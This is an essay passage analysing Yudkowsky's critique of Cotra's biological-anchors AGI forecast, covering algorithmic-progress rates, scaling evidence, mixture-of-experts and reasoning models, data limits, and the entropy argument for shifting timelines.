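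Alexander noticed that the record also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's own expectations. Yudkowsky says Moravec predicted AGI too early, which would usually be a reason to make the next forecast later. Yet he concludes that Cotra's date is too late, because he thinks new methods will bring AGI sooner than her model allows. He may well be right, but he can't infer that from past forecasts that were too early.

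## Whether better algorithms can be treated as a steady rate

Yudkowsky expects AGI earlier than Cotra's model predicts, largely because he expects researchers to find new methods. Cotra expects new methods too, but her model represents them all with one number per anchor, the time better algorithms take to halve the compute requirement. She estimated this time at roughly two to three years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the Open Philanthropy character proposes including any future discovery in that number. Yudkowsky's character rejects this because he expects new methods to use computation differently.

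A steady rate is a stricter assumption than it sounds. Let f(C) be the best performance that researchers could get from C FLOP in 2020. If algorithms halve the requirement every h years, then in year t the same C FLOP should give

f(C × 2^((t − 2020)/h)).

If h is two and a half years, one FLOP in 2030 achieves as much as sixteen did in 2020. The multiple is the same whatever the size of the model or the difficulty of the task. On a graph of performance against the logarithm of computation, the curve therefore shifts sideways without changing shape. Yudkowsky thinks discoveries do change its shape, because older methods often stop improving at a level that newer ones easily pass.

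### How Cotra chose the rate

Cotra's report distinguishes steady, incremental progress from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. Scott Alexander quotes the passage in his 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. The halving time covers only incremental progress. The model leaves little room for breakthroughs, since in the 10% of cases where none of the anchors is enough, Cotra assumes that transformative AI doesn't arrive before 2100.

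Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, halved every sixteen months. They also cited figures showing that, on unchanged hardware, the time commercial programs took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved every thirteen months between 1996 and 2017. An older survey of six fields by Katja Grace, as Christiano summarised it, gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

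Cotra's figure is at the slow end of everything she looked at. She argued that it is hard to optimise for a system nobody has built, and that a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems at once, such as vision, language and motor control. Both reasons are plausible, but she admitted that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would adjust in the opposite direction.

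Hernandez and Brown themselves found faster rates outside image recognition. Google's Transformer, the 2017 network design that the GPT models use, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less training computation, or a halving every six months. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached the level of the earlier AlphaGo Zero with eight times less, or three halvings in about a year. A forecaster who started from those cases would have assumed a much faster rate.

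All these studies also start from an old result and measure how little computation newer methods need to reproduce it. Cotra instead needed to know how much computation the methods of 2020 would take to produce something that nobody has yet achieved. The two answers agree if the curve keeps its shape, but can otherwise differ widely.

### Three tests on the past

Yudkowsky tests the model in the direction Cotra needed, from old methods to modern results. If better algorithms halve the computation required for a result every two to three years, old methods should be able to produce a modern result with a predictable amount of extra computation. The total computation doubles for every halving time between the old methods and the result.

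| Modern result | Methods allowed | Years apart | Extra compute, 3-year halving | Extra compute, 2-year halving | Yudkowsky's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's performance (2019) | before the Transformer (2017) | 2 | 1.6 times | 2 times | about 2 times |
| Professional-level Go, as by AlphaGo (2016) | those of 2006 | 10 | 10 times | 32 times | 8 to 16 times |
| Any deep-learning result of 2021 | those of 2006 | 15 | 32 times | 181 times | about 50 times |

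His figure of 50 corresponds to a halving time of about two years and eight months, so he has not biased the test by choosing an extreme rate. The claims are still hard to believe, because researchers in 2006 had so few ways to turn extra computation into better results that fifty times more of it would probably not have produced anything like a 2021 language model.

A faster rate doesn't fix the model either. With Hernandez and Brown's sixteen-month halving time, the multiple for the last test rises from 50 to about 2,400. That makes the claim easier to satisfy, but if the old method has stopped improving, no multiple is large enough.

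Yudkowsky's Open Philanthropy character offers one defence, that its model does a great job of fitting the past. In place of an explanation, Yudkowsky writes only that he cannot predict what they would say.

Kokotajlo wanted to see a real answer to this part of the essay more than to most others. He guessed that the halving time is an average, so algorithms will have improved much faster than that on some problems. In a later exchange with Adam Shimi, he added that ordinary progress is probably slower than a halving every two and a half years, that occasional breakthroughs are much faster, and that the two together are faster than Cotra's rate. He also thought progress was really hard to predict, because so much depends on whether and when the breakthroughs come.

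This is a good argument for using an average rate, but it leaves the arrival date very uncertain. Suppose that ordinary progress halves the requirement every four years, and that a breakthrough divides it by 100 about once a decade. Over ten years the requirement falls by a factor of nearly 600, which is an average halving time of thirteen months. Thirty years would bring three breakthroughs on average, but if they come at random, one or five would not be surprising, and the requirement would be 10^8 times lower with five than with one. These numbers are invented, but they show how somebody could know the average exactly and still get the date wrong by decades.

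### What a team could have done with unlimited money

Cotra replied to Kokotajlo that she defines the compute requirement as the amount a good team would buy under its cheapest successful plan, which makes the tests look less absurd. The team has two to five years, and Cotra mentions budgets as large as ten quadrillion dollars. At 2020 prices, even one quadrillion dollars would have bought about 10^32 FLOP, a billion times the compute used in the largest training run of 2019.

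Under this definition, a team in 2006 has until about 2011 to invent something better than 2006's Go programs, rather than having to run those programs on sixteen times AlphaGo's hardware. It also has enough computers to run as many experiments as it likes. Cotra thought such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was not sure what the ratios would be.

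Cotra may well be right about Go. Researchers already knew how to train networks of a few layers by 2006, and a team that could run millions of experiments might have learned to train deeper ones within five years. But her answer makes the requirement for 2006 depend on what a hypothetical team would have invented by 2011. A steady halving time then becomes a claim about how the inventions of such teams would change from year to year, which nobody can measure. Hernandez and Brown counted the FLOP that published networks used, so their rate describes a different quantity from the one Cotra defined.

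### Chess, in both directions

The chess experiments that Christiano commissioned and the researcher Hippke ran are the clearest case of the two directions giving different results. In them, Stockfish 8 matched Fritz, the 1995 champion, using about one-fiftieth of the computation.

A fiftyfold reduction in roughly twenty years is a halving every three and a half years, at the slow edge of the range that Cotra used. But that rate describes the computing power needed to reach the 1995 standard. No comparable rate exists for reaching the 2015 standard with 1995 software, because the old programs basically never get there, however much computing power they have.

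Christiano chose Stockfish 8 because later versions evaluate positions with a neural network, which takes computation to train, and he wanted to compare only the computation used during play. The experiments therefore leave out one way that hardware improves software, and they probably understate how well the best program of the 2020s could play on a 1995 machine.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, tried to describe the graphs with a formula. Ignoring constants, he took a program's strength to be roughly

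log(log C) + t,

where C is computation and t is time, which stands for better software. If C grows exponentially, as e^t, then log C equals t and the strength is log t + t. It rises at a rate of 1/t + 1, where the first term comes from hardware and the second from software. Hardware dominates early and software dominates later, although neither input ever changes its growth rate. Steiner had fitted this by eye, and he expected other problems to scale differently.

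He also disputed Shulman's claim that new algorithms work badly on old hardware. He wrote that modern Stockfish beats historical programs given the same resources, except on computers so old that they lack the memory to load it. Steiner agreed that researchers adapt their software to the hardware they have, but thought software could still change the computing power AGI needs by more than twenty orders of magnitude and be much less predictable than hardware.

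### Xu's ranges and Kosoy's objection

On Mark Xu's account, each algorithm keeps improving with more computation only over a certain range. This explains the chess results well, since the standard of 2015 lies beyond the old programs' range. Xu counted most of the resulting progress as hardware progress, because he thinks a new algorithm mainly lets researchers keep benefiting from more computation.

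In a comment that Alexander reprinted on Astral Codex Ten, Xu supported this with a comparison from OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had trained Transformers and LSTMs, the leading kind of network for text before 2017, at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can look back at every earlier word directly. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as the Transformers did, but were worse on later ones.

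Kosoy objected to the step from this picture to a forecast. She asked why a smooth relation between computation and performance would persist across very different algorithms, which she found suspicious. Xu answered that AGI needs some number of FLOP with 2020 methods, and that a FLOP in a later year is equivalent to N FLOP in 2020, where N grows smoothly. If N were 1,000 in 2045, then 10^32 FLOP in that year would count as 10^35 in 2020 terms. He said that an algorithm may hit diminishing returns but researchers will predictably move to the next one, and he expected N to continue along its trend.

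Kosoy replied with the question she also put to Kokotajlo: what could an amount of 2020 FLOP mean if 2020 methods stop improving before they reach it? Perhaps Xu meant to extend the 2020 curve as if it had never flattened, but that requires a scale of ability that covers old systems, new systems and people. Chess has Elo ratings, which are based on game results. Kosoy asked whether anybody had a "real life elo" for comparing modern algorithms with humans, and noted that Cotra's neural-network anchors didn't use one.

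Xu had already conceded part of this. He thought the main problem was estimating the original requirement, which might fail in the same way as an estimate of AGI's needs in 1950 watts. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's comparison with the brain's electricity use.

Progress since then has fit the smooth picture better than Kosoy expected. Yudkowsky guessed in 2021 that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Alexander concluded in 2026 that the scaling laws have mostly held, and that new techniques have had the same kind of effect as multiplying the amount of computation. But the systems companies built used many techniques developed after 2020, so their success doesn't quite test what 2020's methods would have achieved alone.

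### Rates measured since the report

Language models provide a much better measure of progress than AlexNet. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed score had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to fourteen months. Alexander reports a similar current figure from Epoch AI, a threefold gain in efficiency every year, which John Crox used in 2025 to check a successor to Cotra's model. Cotra had assumed a gain of about 1.3 times a year.

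| Measurement | What the researchers held fixed | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012 to 2019 | 16 months |
| Hernandez and Brown | a 2014 system's score on translation | 2014 to 2017 | 6 months |
| Hippke's chess experiments | championship strength of 1995 | about 20 years | 42 months |
| Ho and colleagues | scores on predicting text | 2012 to 2023 | 8 months (5 to 14) |
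| Epoch AI, as Alexander reports it | performance of leading models | recent years | about 8 months |
| Cotra's assumption | a transformative model | from 2020 | 24 to 42 months |

Ho and colleagues give a wide interval for the halving time, from five to fourteen months. Extrapolated over ten years, the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 44,000 in the computation required.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes Cotra's error to the task she used to measure progress. He writes that later research showed that apparent progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements, and hard ones, where much remains to find. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. The choice of task explains most of the error, but Cotra also assumed a gain of 1.3 times a year when Hernandez and Brown's own figure was 1.7. Measured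 in how many times a year the computation needed halves, her choice of a rate below theirs accounts for about a third of the gap between her rate and Epoch AI's, and the choice of task accounts for the rest.

If Alexander is right about easy and hard tasks, algorithmic progress has no single rate at a given moment. The computing power required falls slowly for tasks AI learned years ago and quickly for tasks it has only just learned. Cotra had to guess the rate for something AI could not do at all. This pattern suggests a rate at least as fast as the one for newly learned tasks, but she cautiously chose a slower one. The fast rate may last only while a task is new, however, in which case extending it for decades would overestimate progress.

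### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the sources of the gains from better algorithms. They started from an estimate, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that these algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that those innovations accounted for less than a factor of ten. Other innovations, taken from published results, added less than another factor of ten. Together these explained a gain of at most 100 times, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

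They trained LSTMs and Transformers at increasing sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, while the benefits of many other innovations changed little. Including that growth, they could account for a gain of about 6,900 times, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Since nobody has trained an LSTM with the computation of a 2023 model, the figure relies on extrapolating from smaller experiments.

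A simplified calculation shows how one invention can be worth different amounts. Suppose that a network's error falls as a power of its training computation, C^−a for an LSTM and C^−b for a Transformer, where b is larger than a, and that the two are equally good at some small amount C₀. To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, the LSTM needs more computation by a factor of

(C / C₀)^(b/a − 1).

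If b/a is 1.2 (an invented figure), the Transformer saves a factor of 10 when C is 10^5 times C₀ and a factor of 100 when C is 10^10 times C₀. The measured efficiency of algorithms rises tenfold between those two points without any new discovery, because companies have bought more chips.

The gain that remains for small models, under 100 times in eleven years, implies a halving time of at least twenty months. This is consistent with Cotra's estimate of two to three years, which would give a gain of between 13 and 45 times over the same period. Her rate was reasonable for progress at a fixed small scale but much too slow for the frontier, where scale-dependent gains are largest. Shulman also seems right that some software progress is really a result of hardware. If spending on computation slowed, much of what looks like algorithmic progress would slow with it, and a model that multiplies the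 two as separate trends would miss this.

But the largest gain changed the slope of the curve, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a different way of consuming computation and to Cannell's point that the important advances change how performance scales. The GPT-2 test was about this change. An LSTM would probably have needed more than twice the computation to match GPT-2, and the factor would be larger for GPT-3. An eleven-year average that comes mostly from one 2017 design is also a weak basis for predicting when the next such design will come.

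### Mixture-of-experts models

Yudkowsky's example of a discovery that might upset the calculation was the mixture-of-experts model, a network made of many sub-networks that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. He said he didn't expect the technique to go anywhere, but also that he wouldn't have mentioned it if he had thought it promising, because he did not want to bring AGI closer. His dismissal therefore tells us little about his real forecast. He wrote that if the technique did work, even a shift that small would invalidate Cotra's figures, provided that it cut the computing needed by more than half every two years.

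The mixture-of-experts technique did work, and many leading models now use it. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. That undermines the roughly constant ratio of computation to parameters that Cotra used to size her model, though she named Google's mixture-of-experts model GShard as an exception. In her training formula, with α at 0.8, a model with eighteen times as many parameters and the same computation per token should need about ten times as much training. But companies adopted these models because they get more performance from the same training budget.

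The gain seems to have been real but limited. Google researchers reported in 2021 that their Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, trained four times as fast as a comparable standard model, and up to seven times as fast at smaller sizes. At Cotra's rate, a fourfold speedup equals about five years of progress and a sevenfold speedup about seven, which meets Yudkowsky's condition. But both are less than one order of magnitude, and the plausible requirements in the forecast span more than ten. A forecaster can include a few discoveries of this size in an average rate without much harm, as the Open Philanthropy character had proposed.

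### Computation spent on thinking

A different change came in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. A user can get better answers from such a model by letting it reason for longer, without more training. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete began to grow faster at about the time of o1's release, so Alexander counts this change as one of only two visible kinks in the history of AI. The other is the jump in the size of training runs around 2010.

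He doesn't think it is the paradigm shift Yudkowsky predicted, since it was probably too small to matter in a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. That seems fair as a judgment on the date. Companies still build these systems by training large Transformers, and the reasoning adds to what they gain from training.

The computation a model uses to answer questions is harder to fit into a single rate, because Cotra's requirement counts only the FLOP for training. If a model can make up for less training by using more computation on each question, the training requirement for a given ability depends on how much the user will pay to run the model. A measured fall in that requirement may mean that researchers found a better algorithm, or only that they moved some of the computation from training to answering.

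## Whether the estimate is a bound, and in which direction it errs

Better algorithms lower the compute requirement whether they come steadily or in jumps. Yudkowsky argues that knowledge is rarely lost, so the compute needed to build AGI by the best known method should keep falling. He expects researchers to choose whichever methods need the least compute and work soonest, and to look harder for shortcuts than any forecaster does. He therefore calls Cotra's date predictably too late. But he also argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that her estimate is useless, and his Open Philanthropy character notices the tension between these two criticisms.

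### The dilemma

The character gives Yudkowsky a choice. He can accept that the route in Cotra's report would work with roughly the computation she allows. Her date is then a soft upper bound, which is informative even though AGI may well come sooner. Or he can argue that the route might not work, or might need far more computation than she allows. Her date is then not an upper bound, but he has no reason to call it predictably late, because the error could go either way.

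Yudkowsky's character admits that "there's some justice to that" and revises his position to say that the biological estimate, on its own terms, gives very little information about when AGI will arrive. Separately, he thinks Cotra's dates are too late, based on his own model of the world.

The character had already raised a similar objection about Moravec. Applied in 1988, Yudkowsky's reasoning would seem to imply that engineers would find a method that needed less computation than the brain's, so AGI should arrive before 2010. Yudkowsky replies that he did call Moravec's figure too high as a minimum, and also useless for timing, but he gives the objection some weight. He is right to, because computers passed Moravec's figure and no AGI followed. Engineers can reduce the computation that a working method needs, but in 1988 nobody had a method that could produce a mind with 10^13 operations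 per second.

Evolution's total is a better starting point, since evolution did produce people. Yudkowsky therefore had fairly good reason to call the 2006 poster's 10^43 operations a predictable overestimate. Cotra's neural-network anchors have no such precedent, and the dilemma applies fully to them.

The revised position is consistent. Transformative AI arrives when either the enormous training run or some other route first succeeds, so Yudkowsky can know little about the run and still expect another route to succeed soon. But he then needs a good deal of confidence in the other routes. Cotra's curve gives a 50% chance that somebody can afford the run by 2052. If he thinks an affordable run has a 20% chance of working, the run contributes 10% by that year. If the routes are independent, the others then need about a 44% chance of success by 2052 to bring the total to 50%. Somebody who gave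 the run a 90% chance of working would need only about 9% from the others.

The more Yudkowsky doubts that the training run in Cotra's estimate would work, the more he needs other support for an early date. Karnofsky complained in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky seems to expect AGI sooner than Cotra does, by an entirely different path, but doesn't argue for this.

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reads Yudkowsky as arguing that AGI will come before the 2050s, because either deep learning pays off quickly or researchers who face a thirty-year wait find something better in the meantime. Both points are in Yudkowsky's essay. He allows that a world that ended in 2025 might have used technology much like that of 2021, and he thinks three decades is long enough for a busy field to change its methods substantially. He also denies that expecting a new paradigm around 2040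 commits him to AGI after 2040, because a smaller advance within deep learning could upset Cotra's calculation first.

In 2026 Alexander judged that deep learning had paid off quickly and that Yudkowsky's reasoning was "basically on the mark". That verdict is a little early, since AGI hasn't arrived. Neither case covers a world in which deep learning stalls and nobody finds a replacement for decades. It is also awkward for Yudkowsky that the deep learning case was the one that came true, because he had doubted that the methods of 2020 would scale far enough.

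### From evolution's cost towards one brain's

Yudkowsky offers people who insist on a biological anchor a spectrum from evolution's computation down to one brain's, which illustrates the ratchet. He imagines that in 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer knew so little that the quick route to AGI that needed the least computation, perhaps 10^43 operations, would have been a vast evolutionary tournament between programs.

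His two ends have different units, because evolution's figure is a total and a running brain's is a speed. If the brain's figure is replaced with Cotra's 10^24 FLOP for a human upbringing, the ends are nineteen orders of magnitude apart, and the ten that he credits to gradient descent cover a little over half the distance. Yudkowsky expects further movement in the same direction. He argues that deep learning has already replaced much of the knowledge that brute force can replace, so the first AGI will probably use more knowledge and less computation than a simple extension of today's methods. He advises against calculating a date from this, since researchers in the laboratories may know of improvements that outsiders don't.

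Kokotajlo was right that Cotra's model already has this structure, but its requirement falls much more slowly than Yudkowsky's, who attributes a drop of ten orders of magnitude to a single change of method. If algorithms halve the requirement every three years, a drop that large takes about a century, and Cotra's cap on progress would stop it long before then. At the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI measured for recent models, it takes 21 years.

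Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He found it hard to believe that AI in 2040 would still resemble the big networks behind Cotra's longer-horizon anchors. But he drew the opposite conclusion about the bound, arguing that if current methods have a 50% chance of working, much better ones should raise the chance well above 50%. He therefore treated even the medium-horizon anchor, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, as a soft upper bound. This answer to the dilemma depends on the premise that the route would probably work.

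### Would a scaled-up GPT have worked?

Yudkowsky rejected the premise that the architecture Cotra describes could produce human-level intelligence, calling it "not only tentative but probably false". He had guessed that the exact GPT design, even at brain size, would stall soon after GPT-3 and behave as GPT-4 would, "but not much better". He was writing more than a year before GPT-4 came out, so by that name he meant whatever the next model turned out to be.

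Karnofsky didn't think the exact design would work either. He expected a similar design to work, given decades more to invent improvements and build training environments, and he called this slightly modified claim "tentative and probably true". Both men could be right, since Yudkowsky's guess excluded those later inventions.

Nobody has run the experiment Yudkowsky described, which would take 10^31 FLOP even by the lowest of Cotra's neural-network medians. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, includes estimates of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's larger model of early 2025. These estimates deserve some caution because they come from a note that the AI model Claude wrote, citing Epoch AI. But even if they were ten times too low, both training runs would fall far short of 10^31 FLOP.

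Within the range that companies have tried, scaling did better than Yudkowsky expected. After GPT-4's release, he said it was in some ways a bit beyond where he had thought the paradigm would go, and that he didn't know what GPT-5 would be like. The scaling laws, which relate computation to prediction error, mostly held, but they don't predict how much useful ability each further increase in computation will add. GPT-4.5 improved on its predecessors but did worse at mathematics than cheaper OpenAI models that had learned to reason.

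Those models combine reasoning at run time with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, earlier GPT generations each used about a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, while GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress sped up anyway, and the post attributes much of this to reasoning at run time. It argues that run-time reasoning is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it altered how performance scales.

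One commenter on the post partly defended Cotra, arguing that reasoning at run time gave the field about two years of progress at almost no cost, but that pushing it further soon costs more than hiring a person. The commenter also estimated that reinforcement learning is a thousand to a million times less efficient than training on text, and thought it had produced large gains partly because companies had been spending almost nothing on it. The commenter didn't show how they reached the efficiency figures. The point about low initial spending is more solid, because spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total budget only until it makes up a large share of it.

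Whether such systems count as the same architecture depends on whose claim we are testing. They are still large Transformers that learn by gradient descent. Yudkowsky described an improved mixture-of-experts design as "very much within the deep learning paradigm", and that is a bigger change to the network. Cotra's picture also included learning by trial and error from the start. Her enormous training run uses tasks with delayed feedback, which is closer to reinforcement learning than to predicting text. So the reasoning models are good evidence for Karnofsky's version of the premise. We can learn little from them about Yudkowsky's guess, except that companies found better uses for their money than enlarging the exact GPT design.

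Jacob Cannell thought that design was hardly worth considering. He compared it to forecasting AGI by scaling up the neural networks of 2005, even though much better methods were probably already possible in 2021. If he was right, Cotra's bound is loose, but that doesn't make it false.

Running costs could in principle invalidate the bound, since Cotra's requirement covers only training, but on her numbers they probably don't. A model that does 10^16 FLOP per second would have cost about $360 an hour to run at 2020 prices, and would cost about $1.40 by 2040 if the price of computation halves every two and a half years. A system that explored a hundred lines of reasoning at once would cost about $140 an hour in 2040, which is expensive for most jobs but affordable for much scientific research.

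### Data and training environments

A shortage of data could also invalidate the bound. The commenter greghb made this objection under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Karnofsky called it one of the most compelling objections to Cotra's report and found it stronger than the points Yudkowsky focused on.

In Cotra's formula, the model does 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, so dividing a training run's total FLOP by 10^16 gives the seconds of experience the run needs.

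| Anchor | Median FLOP | Experience at human speed | Time for 8 billion people to live through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 30 million years | a day and a half |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 100 billion years | 12 years |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 300 trillion years | 40,000 years |

Records of human activity could not supply enough experience for the long-horizon run, so most of it would have to come from simulated environments or from AI systems practising on one another. The formula leaves out the computation needed to run those environments. AGI may not need this much experience, since a better learner would need less, but the omission makes the brute-force route's FLOP figure a less reliable upper bound than it appears.

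greghb was also unsure that text contained enough of the right information. A model that predicts the next word more accurately must have learned something, but nobody knew how much general ability a given score implied. Kokotajlo had cited an essay that linked the scores to human judgments of how natural the output seemed, and greghb pointed out that it relied on two experiments with 8 and 24 data points. Physics was greghb's test case. A textbook with the answers at the back rewards a model that can do the exercises, yet greghb doubted that GPT-3 was learning physics and knew of no good way to check. (greghb had worked on language benchmarks and told readers to discount the opinion accordingly.)

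Kokotajlo had answered that money can buy data and that people need little of it, but Karnofsky sided with greghb on most points. He thought that a newly initialised Transformer, unlike an infant's brain, can't make use of a lifetime of experience. He also doubted Kokotajlo's suggestion that many separate tasks would each be transformative if AI could do them, because if so, such transformations would have been more common in history.

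He kept roughly the same dates anyway. If computation became plentiful and data scarce, he expected companies to work on getting more data, and several decades seemed long enough for them to succeed. The internet would keep growing, and companies could record researchers at work or design products to collect data. Scientific and engineering work leaves an unusually full digital record, and automating it might be enough for transformative AI. Competition between AI systems could also create a demanding environment for them, much as competition between people did for humans, although he expected this to take a lot of computation.

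Later events have supported part of each view. In the Bankless interview *Dwarkesh Patel*, the podcaster recalled that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had called internet text the fossil fuel of AI, a reservoir that built up over decades. Companies have since added training on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Models now routinely solve textbook physics exercises, so their training contained more of the needed signal than greghb feared. But the commenter who defended Cotra under *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* thought that training on checkable answers had produced more uneven and less general abilities than people expected, which one would predict if good environments were scarce.

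### What would show the bound failing

An estimate with several uncertain factors can still be fairly good, because the errors partly cancel. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* calculates that five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, typically leave the answer wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one of the guesses is wrong by an infinite factor, so is the answer. Cotra's bound fails in this way if no amount of computation makes methods like those of 2020 work, and less severely if they work only with far more computation than the bound allows.

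The clearest evidence would come if effective compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, passed the anchors without producing transformative AI. If each anchor is treated as a single number, passing 10^36 FLOP without that result would eliminate 65% of Cotra's original weight and raise the chance that none of her anchors is enough from 10% to about 29%. Passing 10^31 would be much weaker evidence, since it would eliminate only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together hold a quarter of the weight.

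A failure of the premise might show up sooner in individual training runs. If a company trained a close relative of its best model with a hundred times more computation and a matching supply of good data, a negligible gain would be strong evidence against the premise. GPT-5's small increase in computation doesn't count, because OpenAI spent its effort elsewhere. If the problem were instead a shortage of data, models would keep improving at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but stay poor at long, open-ended work however much computation they got.

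Alexander wrote in February 2026 that only people who expect the current paradigm to fail still gave dates beyond the 2040s. Those people reject Cotra's premise, so they should expect the results above to stall. An early AGI would not settle the matter in her favour, however, because researchers might reach it with far less computation than the brain-sized run. Her date would then have been too late, as Yudkowsky thought, and nobody would know whether the brain-sized run would have worked.

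## How far an uncertain forecaster should move towards the report's date

Yudkowsky expects AGI before Cotra's date, but admits he has no calculation to support this. Shortly before he wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he met a member of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. This person was puzzled, and even offended, that Yudkowsky was not moving his estimate towards Open Philanthropy's to the extent that he was uncertain. Yudkowsky later wrote in the comments that this meeting inspired the essay more than his published debates with Christiano and Cotra did.

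In the essay, Yudkowsky gives the argument to Humbali, a character he invented to argue for modesty. The Open Philanthropy character protests that the foundation never endorsed the argument, and Yudkowsky's character fully agrees.

### Humbali's argument from entropy

Entropy is a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

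H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about half a bit. For a fixed list of outcomes, entropy is highest when they are all equally likely.

Humbali starts from Yudkowsky's admission that his behaviour implies a median well before 2050. He infers that Yudkowsky's forecast puts more probability than Cotra's on each year in which AGI might arrive, and so has lower entropy. Humbali thinks anybody who might be wrong should move towards higher entropy, which for Yudkowsky means a later median.

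The arithmetic is right in the simple case where AGI has the same chance of arriving every year. Doubling the median wait then adds one bit of entropy, so a forecast with a median of thirty years has one more bit than a forecast with a median of fifteen. But a median of sixty years would add another bit, and Humbali gives no reason to stop at thirty.

Yudkowsky therefore asks Humbali about a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. Somebody might reach it by reasoning that humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so it will probably take about as long again. This forecast has nearly eleven bits more entropy than the thirty-year one. It also implies a probability of about 99% that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, and Humbali concedes that he would call such a claim overconfident. A forecast with very high entropy can therefore be extremely confident about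 whether AGI will arrive in the period people care about.

### Doubt can bring the date forward

Humbali also assumes that a more spread-out forecast must have a later median. In the invented forecasts below, AGI is certain to arrive by the end of the 2060s, and the probability within each decade is spread evenly.

| Decade | Clustered around 2050 | Some probability moved earlier | Clustered figures in another order |
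|---|---|---|---|
| 2020s | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 2030s | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| 2040s | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| 2050s | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 2060s | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Median | 2051 | 2042 | 2033 |
| Entropy | 2.01 bits | 2.30 bits | 2.01 bits |

Moving 30 percentage points from the 2040s and 2050s to the two earlier decades raises the entropy and makes the median nine years earlier. The forecast in the last column has the same entropy as the clustered forecast, but its median is eighteen years earlier. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, while the median also depends on which decades they are assigned to.

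The commenter davidad found a deeper problem. Entropy has a definite value only after somebody decides which stretches of time count as equal, and nothing about AGI settles that choice. Suppose a forecaster is sure AGI will take between 1 and 128 years. If every year counts equally, the most spread-out forecast has a median of about 64 years. If every doubling of the wait counts equally, so that 1 to 2 years is as likely as 64 to 128, the median is about 11 years. Each forecast has the highest possible entropy on its own scale. Davidad concluded that maximizing entropy is only as justified as the choice of scale, which is itself a prior, a belief held before seeing the evidence.

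### What a mistake should change

Two other commenters, Adele Lopez and Rafael Harth, answered Humbali by pointing out that a forecast already includes its author's uncertainty. A forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 should already have allowed for being wrong when choosing 60%, and so has no reason to change the forecast without new evidence.

This works for an ideal forecaster, but real ones often write down what their favourite model implies and forget to allow for the model being wrong. They should correct for this, but the correction could make their forecasts earlier or later. Harth argued that people who discover a mistake should return to what they believed before they made it, and that a forecast with more entropy is not necessarily closer to that earlier belief. Somebody who expected AGI in fifteen years, changed this to twenty-five because of a calculation,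 and then found an error in the calculation should go back to fifteen. If everybody had started out expecting AGI in five years, doubt about their later reasoning would make their forecasts earlier.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that people sometimes misread evidence or give it the wrong weight, and that correcting this moves them back towards their prior. But he thought they usually go wrong because they never considered the right hypothesis. They can correct for this by asking what the missing hypotheses probably have in common, even if nobody can describe any of them in detail. Soares expected that the true route to AGI, whatever it was, would make the brain's computation look irrelevant, and he read Yudkowsky's arguments as reasons to expect AGI sooner than the report did.

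That conclusion depends on what forecasters have missed. Unknown algorithms would bring AGI closer, but an unknown obstacle, such as a skill that the available data can't teach, would delay it. Soares's method is better than Humbali's because it makes people say which they expect, but it doesn't guarantee an earlier date.

Yudkowsky does move his own forecasts slightly later, because events have tended to take longer than he guessed. He bases this adjustment on his own past errors, not on the 2050 date, and says that reading Cotra's report did not change his estimate "in the slightest".

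He also objects that "what if you're wrong?" sounds just as forceful after a correction as before it. If somebody moves from 2035 to 2040 because of the question, Humbali can ask it again at 2040 and at 2045, and would be satisfied only when the forecaster reached Humbali's own date.

### Whose forecast to fall back on

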